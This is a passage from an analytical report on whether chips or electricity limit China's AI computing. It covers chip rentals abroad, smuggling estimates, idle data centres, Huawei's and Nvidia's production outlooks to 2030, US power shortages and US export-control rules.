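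At 118 yuan an hour, a card that costs 250,000 yuan would earn back its price in three months. Two hours of revenue are too few to show what a card earns in a year, and DeepSeek also has to pay for servers, staff and research. But a company earning close to this much from each card would gain far more from another card than from cheaper electricity.

### Renting chips abroad

Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and gives priority to overseas providers, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*. Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that soon after releasing Kimi K3, the company was seeking more Blackwell chips for a larger successor, K4. By early November it was looking for them in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).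 Later that month it abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia because of the new American rule, according to two people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

The deal would have needed very little electricity. Renting an Nvidia B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that rate, $150 million would rent about 2,200 chips for a year. At three kilowatts each, they would draw about 7 megawatts, while the solar plant in Zhongwei alone has a capacity of 500 megawatts.

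Cheap Chinese power would not have saved Moonshot much either. Chinese data centres can get electricity for about three cents per kilowatt-hour, according to The Economist's *Leaders are hoping it will make up for its weakness in chips* (2026). If power in Indonesia cost ten cents, powering each chip would cost 30 cents an hour there and 9 cents in China. The difference is less than 3% of the rent, which Moonshot was willing to pay because it wanted the chips.

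People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Moonshot therefore seems to doubt that more electricity and Chinese chips could easily replace the chips it rents overseas. But part of the delay could come from switching to unfamiliar chips and software, which should take less time with practice.

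Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is also late. It was due in November, and the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Business Times also attributes the delay to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. So the delay is weaker evidence of a chip shortage than Moonshot's forecast is.

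Chinese companies also have ordinary reasons to use data centres abroad, such as serving customers there. Serving foreign customers doesn't explain why Moonshot would train models abroad, since training doesn't have to happen near users.

The amount of computing power Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia is hard to measure because the chips never enter China and so don't appear in its trade statistics. The reaction to the American rule suggests that the amount is substantial. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects, according to the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are reconsidering their Nvidia-related budgets for 2027, and Tencent may move up to half of its budget to Chinese suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent,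 Alibaba and ByteDance Weigh Shifting Part of 2027 Nvidia-Related Spending* (2026).

### Chips that reach China despite the controls

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. This appears to be a running total, not an annual figure. If it includes all the power the chips need at the site, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 880,000 H100s or 610,000 newer B200s. Those chips would be equivalent to 0.9 to 1.4 million H100s, at least as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Running them takes about 0.04% of China's generating capacity.

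The public evidence for smuggling comes largely from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of that gap could arise without smuggling, because Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made. Suppose Taiwan sends $1 million of servers directly to China and another $74 million to Malaysia, which then sends them on to China. Taiwan would report $1 million of exports to China, and China would report $75 million of imports from Taiwan. The ratio would be 75 even if every server were legal, and the category includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

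The prices of servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia are more suspicious. The servers had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and Nanos and colleagues say only AI servers cost that much. They put the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips, not counting those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

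SemiAnalysis sells its supply-chain data, so it benefits if people believe the data is important, and outsiders can't check its private sources. The University of Washington declines to give a total, although it considers the smuggling well documented by prosecutions and arrests. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of two, the trade would still be worth several billion dollars a year. Buyers would have little reason to accept the legal risk and go without normal support from Nvidia if Chinese chips and cheap power could do the same job at a similar cost.

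Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that China also legally imported about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, most of them versions with reduced performance. They examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% relied on Western hardware for training.

### Empty data centres

China has built many data centres that are little used. Local governments and companies announced more than 500 AI data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. Nearly 400 more were under construction or planned, according to Irene and Nick's ChinaTalk article *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*. No reliable national figure seems to exist for how much of this capacity is idle, and the partial figures measure different things.

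| What the figure covers | Share in use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New AI computing capacity, according to local publications | As little as 20% | TechRadar |
| One western AI centre | Under 50% of rack space filled, under 30% of installed servers' capacity used | Irene and Nick |
| Some data centres built by local governments | As little as 20% | The Economist |
| Data centres that fail to find customers | 10–20% for years | Zhao and colleagues |
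| Data centres with ready customers | 80% immediately | Zhao and colleagues |

The western centre in the table was using less than 15% of its planned capacity, because under half of its racks were full and under 30% of the installed servers' capacity was in use. The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) cites an even lower use rate, below 5%, but that figure is for ordinary processors in privately held servers and has little to do with AI chips.

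Several mistakes produced the glut. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, describes how local officials subsidised data centres to attract investment and improve their own standing. Many sites were far from customers and skilled staff, and lacked the fibre-optic cables needed to move large amounts of data. Beijing has since told operators to use at least 60% of their capacity, and has banned new large data centres in cities where the existing ones use less than 50% of theirs.

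Many of these buildings also have the wrong chips for training AI models. The Economist visited a giant data centre in Yanggao, a county in the northern province of Shanxi. The centre can draw on wind, solar and coal power, and has a cold climate and a river for cooling. But a manager there said that less than 0.1% of its chips could do the intense calculations that training requires. The Economist considers the shortage of chips a big reason why China isn't yet using its advantage in electricity.

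Idle buildings with a working power supply are strong evidence that electricity is not the national limit. If it were, companies would already have moved chips from sites short of power to places like Yanggao, where connected power is going unused.

These buildings are weaker evidence that chips are the limit. An empty rack suggests a shortage of chips only if someone would use the chips once they arrived. If good AI chips are already installed but have no customers, the problem is more likely to be weak demand, a poor network or software that doesn't work. The western centre with under 30% utilisation already had plenty of unused server capacity, and more chips would have added to it. An old building may also need new wiring and cooling before it can be used for AI, because one CloudMatrix machine draws an average of 35 kilowatts per rack, far more than most racks of ordinary servers.

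Most reports of idle capacity also date from before demand surged in 2026. Moonshot was turning customers away in July while data centres elsewhere stood idle. It needed chips that could run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a data centre in Shanxi with ordinary processors was of little use to it.

Construction has continued despite the glut. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble for new data centres, with towns and counties winning some investments from major cities. In August the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, and DeepSeek reportedly plans a large data centre in the same city (Global Times, 2026, *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan*). AI companies are moving to where power is cheap, as supporters of the electricity view can fairly point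 out, but they would have reason to choose sites with cheap power and land even if chips were the limit.

### Beijing's resistance to Nvidia chips

The Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying some of the chips they want. The Strategist reports that Beijing stopped large technology companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips. In November 2025, the government began subsidising up to half of the electricity bills of data centres that use Chinese chips. These policies are some evidence against the view that China is desperately short of chips, because a government facing such a shortage might be expected to let companies buy as many as they could.

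The most likely explanation is that Beijing is giving up computing power now to become less dependent on the United States later. Huawei and its competitors need customers to pay for new factories and to find faults in their software, and they would lose many of those customers if Nvidia could sell freely. Lau expects restrictions on foreign chips to "speed up" the Chinese industry for much the same reason. Chinese companies must also have wanted Nvidia's chips, or Beijing would not have needed to stop them from buying any. But Beijing's policy means the shortage is partly China's own choice.

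The electricity subsidy partly supports Huang's view, since the government is using cheap power to make up for less efficient chips. But the subsidy can cut total costs only slightly. Irene and Nick cite an estimate that electricity makes up about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt data centre, so halving the bill would save 2.5% of the total. Even if electricity were 15% of the cost, the saving would be 7.5%. By comparison, Huawei was asking 20–50% more for the Ascend 950DT in September than two months earlier.

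### What Chinese companies do with Chinese chips

In the summer of 2026, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards called Sugon 8000 began operating in Zhengzhou, in central China. If it only ran models, it could handle 5–10% of the country's demand for tokens, according to Li. Zhao and colleagues put that demand at 140 trillion tokens a day in March. Each card would have to process 800 to 1,600 tokens a second, which is plausible, since Huawei's 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second in tests and processed input more than three times as fast.

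If the claim is correct, one or two million such cards could have handled all of China's AI use in March. Huawei alone expects to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. This supports Tencent's view that Chinese chips are enough for running models, and it is some of the best evidence against a severe shortage. But token use grew more than a thousandfold between early 2024 and March 2026, and the figure counts only the tokens companies were able to serve, so it leaves out demand from the customers Moonshot turned away. It also leaves out the chips that developers need for training.

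Chinese chips have had the most trouble with training, though they are improving. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) describes using Huawei chips to refine an existing DeepSeek model, a smaller job than training one from scratch. DeepSeek plans to start training its next leading model on Ascend 950DT chips as early as the end of 2026 and calls this its biggest gamble, according to Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026). The hard part is keeping more than 10,000 chips communicating and recovering from failures. Huxiu doesn't expect the full results before 2028.

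Alibaba is more confident. It says it is already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips (Global Times, 2026, *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*). Wu said that "domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected" (Yicai Global, 2026, *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*). This can be consistent with his warning about slower growth, because T-Head's chips may be good enough to train a leading model while T-Head still makes too few of them to serve all of Alibaba's customers. Wu expects production to increase substantially in 2027 or 2028.

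The quality of Chinese models also doesn't rule out a shortage of chips, because a developer needs only enough chips for one large training run to produce a strong model, even if the country as a whole has too few. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading American models on some benchmarks when it came out, although many users found it noticeably slower. Moonshot could also rent Nvidia chips abroad, and a model trained that way is not evidence of what Chinese chips or electricity can do.

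Chinese developers also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has already done the computation needed to find good answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, partly to offset the chip controls (AsiaOne, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*). Better algorithms also save computing power. None of these explanations requires China to have plenty of chips or cheap electricity.

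### Local power shortages

Electricity is scarce in some places where companies want to put data centres. In Datong, a coal-mining city in Shanxi, computing used more than 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about 40% more than the year before, and now makes up 26.2% of the load on the local grid. In Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, data centres use almost 30% of the city's electricity. In Gui'an, in the south-west, the power authorities had to build a large substation to double the grid's capacity. The Strategist also reports that data centres are straining the grids of Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen.

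Individual companies may well face delays in these places. A large data centre takes 8 to 24 months to build, while Zhao and colleagues say a substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and build. A company with chips ready for a new site in Shanghai could therefore wait years for power, like Microsoft in the United States.

But Datong also shows how quickly a Chinese city can find more electricity. In 2025 it used about 0.2 gigawatts more on average, enough for roughly 100,000 AI chips at 2 kilowatts each. If one site has no power to spare, companies can often use another. Ulanqab is 300 kilometres from Beijing, and data takes 4.2 milliseconds to travel between them. That delay makes little difference to DeepSeek's users, who typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first word of an answer, according to its December figures.

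Some computing work is harder to move. Sending the data for a large training run across the country can take months, so some companies transport hard drives instead. Companies are also only beginning to shift work between cities when a grid is under strain. In a December 2025 test, State Grid and China Telecom moved the work of 104 AI processors from Shanghai to Fujian in three minutes, which reduced the load on Shanghai's grid by only 50 kilowatts.

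## Whether the limit will move by 2030

Some analysts see no fixed winner, because both countries' shortages could ease within a few years. According to the University of Washington, the United States has chips and money but can't connect enough electricity, while China has electricity but too few chips to fill its data centres. DIGITIMES also links American data-centre policy to China's chances of catching up. On this view, the country whose shortage ends first will gain ground. Musk and OpenAI fear that America's shortage will last longer.

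This is a fair description of 2026, but the two shortages may differ greatly in size. Comparing them requires estimates of how many chips China could make by 2030 and how much American computing power a lack of electricity could hold back.

### How much memory China could make

Epoch AI's detailed model of chip production stops at 2028, when Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents a year using only Chinese memory. Epoch AI offers only a rough scenario for 2030. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by then, and the share of that capacity going to HBM could rise from 9% in 2026 to more than 30%. Together, these changes would give CXMT about ten times the HBM capacity it has at the end of 2026.

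Other Chinese companies are expanding too, and by some estimates the country's total DRAM capacity will reach 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. Epoch AI deliberately assumes a more optimistic 2 million, with 30% going to HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times the figure for the end of 2026. Huawei could then make roughly 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

The result depends heavily on the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications. Epoch AI guesses that it will do 16,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and carry 384 gigabytes of HBM. If its 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed, as on the 950, each 980 would equal about four H100s, and the scenario would amount to 3–4.5 million chips. If Huawei gave each chip 512 gigabytes instead, the same HBM would supply only 9–13.5 million H100-equivalents. With 384 gigabytes but 1.4 million wafers a month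 instead of 2 million, the total would be 8–13 million H100-equivalents.

HBM output would also have to rise more than fivefold in the two years after late 2028, when it is forecast to be about 110,000 wafers a month. CXMT is starting from low yields and very small quantities of HBM.

### Why more memory will help less

As memory becomes less scarce, the weakness of each Huawei chip will matter more. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in arithmetic per chip to grow from nearly seven times in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

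Huawei can make its packages larger, but so can Nvidia. TSMC plans to increase the area of its packages from 5.5 times the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. It also plans to move to a 1.6-nanometre process by 2028 and a 1.4-nanometre one by 2029, while SMIC will probably remain at the equivalent of 5 nanometres or worse until the end of the decade. Nvidia will therefore put more silicon into each package and more transistors into each piece of silicon.

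### Huawei's plan to stack logic dies

Huawei's answer is a technique it calls LogicFolding. Engineers split a circuit between two stacked layers of silicon and join them copper to copper. The transistors stay the same size, but nearly twice as many can fit above each square millimetre of the package. Signals that used to cross the die sideways can take a short vertical path, so the chip can run faster or use less power.

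Stacking could also help with memory. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its edge. Arithmetic units fill the area, while data from HBM enters along the edge, so large dies tend to run short of data. Huawei hopes eventually to bond memory directly onto the face of the logic die, where the space for connections grows as fast as the space for arithmetic units.

The first product is a phone processor. Huawei reports that folding parts of its 2026 Kirin chip raised transistor density by 54%, to 238 million per square millimetre. It also claims either a 41% cut in power or a 13% higher top speed. A phone can't have both at once, because Huawei measured the power saving at a lower speed and voltage.

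Huawei plans to use the technique in phones for several years before the first folded AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030. Phone chips are much easier to stack because they are small and cool. At the defect rate in the earlier yield example, about half of all stacked pairs of phone dies would have two good layers, compared with 12% for dies the size of the Ascend 950's and about 1% for dies of 800 square millimetres. (Factories can test dies first and bond only the good ones, but Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mostly on machines that join whole wafers, and those pair good dies with bad.)

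Heat is another problem. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip draws hundreds, and in a stacked chip some of that heat has to escape through another layer of working silicon. A stacked chip would also use more power than a flat chip with equally dense modern transistors. China's cheap electricity would help pay for that power, but it wouldn't make the chip easier to cool.

China has some advantages in stacking chips. Its memory manufacturer YMTC already bonds layers copper to copper in its storage chips, and export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools. Chinese customers' share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But the controls do cover some of the tools for making vertical connections through the silicon, which matter more once a stack has three or more layers.

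Huawei may need those extra layers soon after 2030. It plans to make phone chips with 292 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030 and 400 million in 2031, but two layers of its current transistors could reach only about 310 million. Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, will reportedly stack two layers of TSMC's 1.6-nanometre logic, giving them more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre. If both companies keep to their plans, Huawei's first folded AI chip will arrive two years after Nvidia's and have a lower density.

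### Chinese EUV machines

China could improve its transistors more directly by building its own EUV machines. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* describes a prototype in a secret Shenzhen laboratory. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that China had still made no chips with its EUV prototype as of August 2026.

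In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype of one important part of an EUV machine, the light source, and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. The source produces 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while ASML's production machines use several hundred. A weak source slows a factory because each exposure takes longer.

Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years. The experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. He said that China announced an older kind of lithography machine several years ago, but that he had yet to hear of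 anyone using it in mass production.

But forecasts about Chinese tools can also be too pessimistic. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China wouldn't make immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC uses for 7-nanometre chips, on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. A month later, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass production, with the first machines due at SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker before the end of the year. That doesn't quite refute the forecast, which was about commercial-scale production, because James gives the Chinese target as five machines a year, against ASML's 130.

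Even if the government met its 2028 target for EUV, it would have little time to affect the number of AI chips in 2030. Engineers would have to turn a prototype into a reliable product, build enough copies for a factory and develop a manufacturing process around them. Epoch AI expects Chinese EUV machines only after 2030.

### When Chinese chips could outrun Chinese power

Goldman Sachs estimates that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030. This is more than 13 times the power that all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025.

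Huawei's 2026 chips need about 2.9 gigawatts for 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3 kilowatts each. If that ratio didn't improve, the 12–18 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario would need 40–59 gigawatts. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, in line with the recent trend for AI hardware, they would need only 10–15 gigawatts. The higher range may be more accurate, since Huawei expects most of its gains to come from larger packages of similar transistors, increasing both computing power and electricity use.

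Even 59 gigawatts is only 15% of the 400 gigawatts of spare capacity Goldman Sachs expects China to have. To use all of it with a single year's chips, Huawei would have to make nearly seven times as many as the top of the optimistic range, assuming no improvement in efficiency. Imports wouldn't change this much either. If China bought Nvidia's entire worldwide output for 2026, 5.9 million chips, they would need about 18 gigawatts at three kilowatts each, less than 5% of the spare capacity.

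Connecting the data centres to the grid could be harder than generating the electricity. Chinese data centres of all kinds used an average of 19 gigawatts in 2025. Adding another 40–59 gigawatts in one year would require a huge amount of construction, and a substation can take three to five years. If China's memory manufacturers did as well as the optimistic scenario assumes, some finished chips might sit unused until their data centres were connected. This is the most plausible way for electricity to become a limit by 2030, but the chip shortage would have to end first.

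### Whether American chips are waiting for power

American developers struggle with "speed-to-power", the term CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* uses for how fast a site can get electricity for its chips. The delays are longest in some of the places where companies most want to build. PJM runs the grid that serves Northern Virginia's many data centres. According to the University of Washington, a new power plant on PJM's grid took less than two years to go from application to commercial operation in 2008, and more than eight in 2025. In a recent auction for future generating capacity, PJM fell short of its own reliability target for the first time, by six gigawatts.

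Equipment is slow to arrive too. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives typical waits of two to four years for a large gas turbine, and one to three years for a gas engine or a large transformer.

Companies have responded by building their own power plants beside their data centres. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for such plants, about 20 of them from the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft signed up for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site generation between January and September 2026.

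Many of these plants avoid the large turbines that Musk found sold out through 2030. OpenAI's new campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each. The number of manufacturers that had won orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid data centres rose from 12 to 22 in the year to September 2026. Musk was right that turbines were scarce, but the shortage was easier to get around than he suggested.

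Ordering equipment is much easier than finishing a power plant. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to supply only about 3 gigawatts of American computing equipment by the end of 2026. That is roughly a tenth of the 28 gigawatts of American AI demand that Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) forecast for that year in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*. On-site plants also need plenty of reserve capacity. In Shackelford County, over 2.1 gigawatts of engines support 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. At that ratio, the full 75 gigawatts would support about 50 gigawatts of computing equipment.

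Permits cause some of the delay. A gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant normally needs a full federal air-quality review, which can add years. Rules for smaller plants differ so much between states that developers choose sites based on those rules. Mississippi let xAI run "temporary" turbines for up to a year without an air permit, then approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant in March 2026. A challenge to the exemption is now in federal court. Other projects have had late pipelines, too few skilled workers or trouble raising money, and some buyers are reselling turbines because their projects failed.

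Politics could make this harder. Texas is likely to host more on-site generation than any other state, in part because permits are easier to get there. DIGITIMES thinks Democrat Gina Hinojosa's victory in the November 2026 governor's election has added uncertainty for projects already delayed by grid connections and environmental reviews.

The best argument that Americans will solve the problem is that they can afford expensive power. A plant for one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $5 billion. A gigawatt runs about 500,000 chips, at 2 kilowatts per chip including its share of the servers. At $40,000 each, the chips cost around $20 billion, so the plant adds about a quarter to their price. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a leading developer can earn up to $100 billion a year from each gigawatt, enough to pay for the plant in 20 days. Most owners will earn much less, but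 even a tenth of that revenue would cover the plant's cost in about 200 days.

Solar panels and batteries could also supply the power, at a higher price. Panels in a sunny state produce about 20% of their rated power on average, so a steady gigawatt needs about 5 gigawatts of panels, plus roughly 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the hours when the panels produce too little. If panels cost 10 to 50 cents a watt, depending on tariffs, and batteries cost $150 per kilowatt-hour, the equipment would cost $3–5 billion. Land, mounting and wiring would add several billion more, and the site would still need a backup for cloudy weeks. A company might accept the expense rather than leave $20 billion of chips idle.

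American construction has kept accelerating so far. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. McKinsey's *Powering AI* says builders are adding American data centres at a pace that requires almost 30 gigawatts of power a year, several times the 5 to 7 gigawatts that DataBank's chief expected in 2025. Planned sites are often delayed, though. OpenAI's Stargate project had only 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026 and planned to have more than 9 by 2029.

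### How many American chips would have to stand idle

A power shortage in the United States could put China level only if it left enough American chips without electricity. The share that would have to stand idle is

*idle share = 1 − (Chinese computing power ÷ American computing power)*

In 2026 Nvidia will make chips with the computing power of about 23 million H100s, and Huawei will make the equivalent of about 0.88 million. Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's, so about 96% of Nvidia's chips would have to sit idle for the two to be equal. Even if a quarter of Nvidia's chips had no electricity, the rest would still provide nearly 20 times as much computing power as Huawei's.

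That comparison does not account for Nvidia's sales outside the United States, other Chinese chipmakers or the restricted Nvidia chips that Nanos and colleagues believe have reached China. Yearly output also excludes chips from earlier years, which are part of the installed stock. The table adjusts for these points, using three-quarters of Nvidia's output as a rough American share.

| Comparison | American side | Chinese side | American share that would have to stand idle |
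|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 output | 23 million | 0.88 million | 96% |
| American share of Nvidia's output, all Chinese makers | 17 million | 1.1 million | 94% |
| The same, plus restricted Nvidia chips in China | 17 million | 2.5 million | 86% |
| AI supercomputers in place in April 2025 | 75% of world performance | 15% | 80% |

The third row favors China because it adds several years of smuggled chips to one year of production. The first three rows leave out Google's chips, which would raise the American total, and the chips Chinese companies rent abroad, which would raise the Chinese total. The last row counts chips from every maker, however they reached China, but its figures are more than a year and a half old.

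Predictions of an American power shortage don't come close to these shares. The University of Washington cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the United States will be 47 gigawatts short by 2028, even with on-site gas plants and reopened nuclear reactors. At three kilowatts per chip, 47 gigawatts would run about 16 million of Nvidia's 2026 chips, which have the computing power of 61 million H100s. Even if the whole shortage fell on AI, it would idle only about half the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 and 2028 combined, leaving out 2027. The other half would be roughly 30 times what Huawei is likely to produce in the same two years. Newer chips do more work per gigawatt, so the loss could be larger, but owners short of power would switch off their oldest chips first.

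The range is much wider for 2030. The next table uses two scenarios for Huawei, Epoch AI's optimistic one and a weaker one in which Huawei makes only 4 million H100-equivalents because yields or the new chip are worse than expected. It also uses three scenarios for Nvidia, in which output stays at its 2028 level, doubles, or grows as much between 2028 and 2030 as it should between 2026 and 2028.

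| Nvidia's output in 2030 | Huawei makes 4 million | Huawei makes 12 million | Huawei makes 18 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 96% idle | 88% idle | 82% idle |
| 200 million | 98% idle | 94% idle | 91% idle |
| 430 million | 99% idle | 97% idle | 96% idle |

The last row is probably too high, because Nvidia would need far more memory and advanced logic than its suppliers make now. The first row is the most useful for judging a long American power shortage. Companies that expect to have no electricity buy fewer chips instead of storing tens of millions of them, so the shortage would mostly slow the growth of Nvidia's sales. Some sales would also move to countries with spare power, including sales to American companies building there. Even if Nvidia's output didn't grow after 2028 and Huawei reached the top of the optimistic range, Huawei would make less than a fifth as much computing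 power as Nvidia in 2030.

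## What each view implies for US export controls

US export controls are one reason Huawei produces so much less computing power than Nvidia. How useful they are depends on what China is short of. If it is short of chips, keeping chips out reduces its computing power. If it is short of electricity, or already has all the chips it needs, the same rules may achieve little and cost American companies a lot of money. The Trump administration loosened the rules in January 2026 and tightened them in November, and Congress may tighten them again this year.

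### Licensed sales of the H200

Until January, the United States normally refused licences to sell China anything as fast as Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption of denial with a case-by-case review. (The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls.)

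The new limit is based on total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H200 doing 8-bit arithmetic has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A chip qualifies for the review if its TPP is below 21,000, about 1.3 times an H100's, and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes a second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify, but the H200 is twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

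The seller has to certify that its exports won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American users. For each chip model, it can ship China no more than half the number it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so Alibaba might get a licence to put H200s in Hangzhou but would probably be refused one for Singapore.

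Washington approved sales of Nvidia chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped. Colette Kress, who was briefly running the company after Huang resigned in November, didn't explain why the sales stopped.

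Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. If all ten approved companies had received that many, the total would be 100,000 chips, and the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales would work out to a believable $24,000 each. But Reuters also reported that another 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At $24,000 each, those would be worth $14.4 billion, six times the quarter's sales. Nvidia may have counted some of them in other quarters or not yet counted them as sales, or the sources may have overstated the number.

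If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026. They would need roughly 1 gigawatt, which China could easily supply.

### Memory, tools and data centres abroad

The H200 rule left the controls on HBM and chipmaking tools in place. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes the December 2024 package that first restricted HBM. The package also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, whose members can't buy most controlled American goods without a licence, and offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted similar rules.

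The rule of 19 November 2026 deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China. That is about 760 H100s, or some 220 of Nvidia's B300s counted by their 4-bit speed. Moonshot would have rented roughly ten times as much in the Indonesian deal it abandoned. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so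 an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts shipments when the company receiving or using the chips, or its parent, is headquartered in the United States, but the exporter must report them. The rule also makes it harder for factories to show that a chip from an unapproved designer isn't an AI processor. Huawei obtained its TSMC dies through another designer's orders, a tactic this check should catch.

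One gap remains because the rule applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, but not when the chip stays in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) could close that gap. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the government has held for nearly twenty years that providing cloud computing isn't an export. RASA would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to chips, wherever they are. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. It still needs the Senate's approval.

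Three other bills may become law sooner because their supporters want to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. When the plan emerged in July, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

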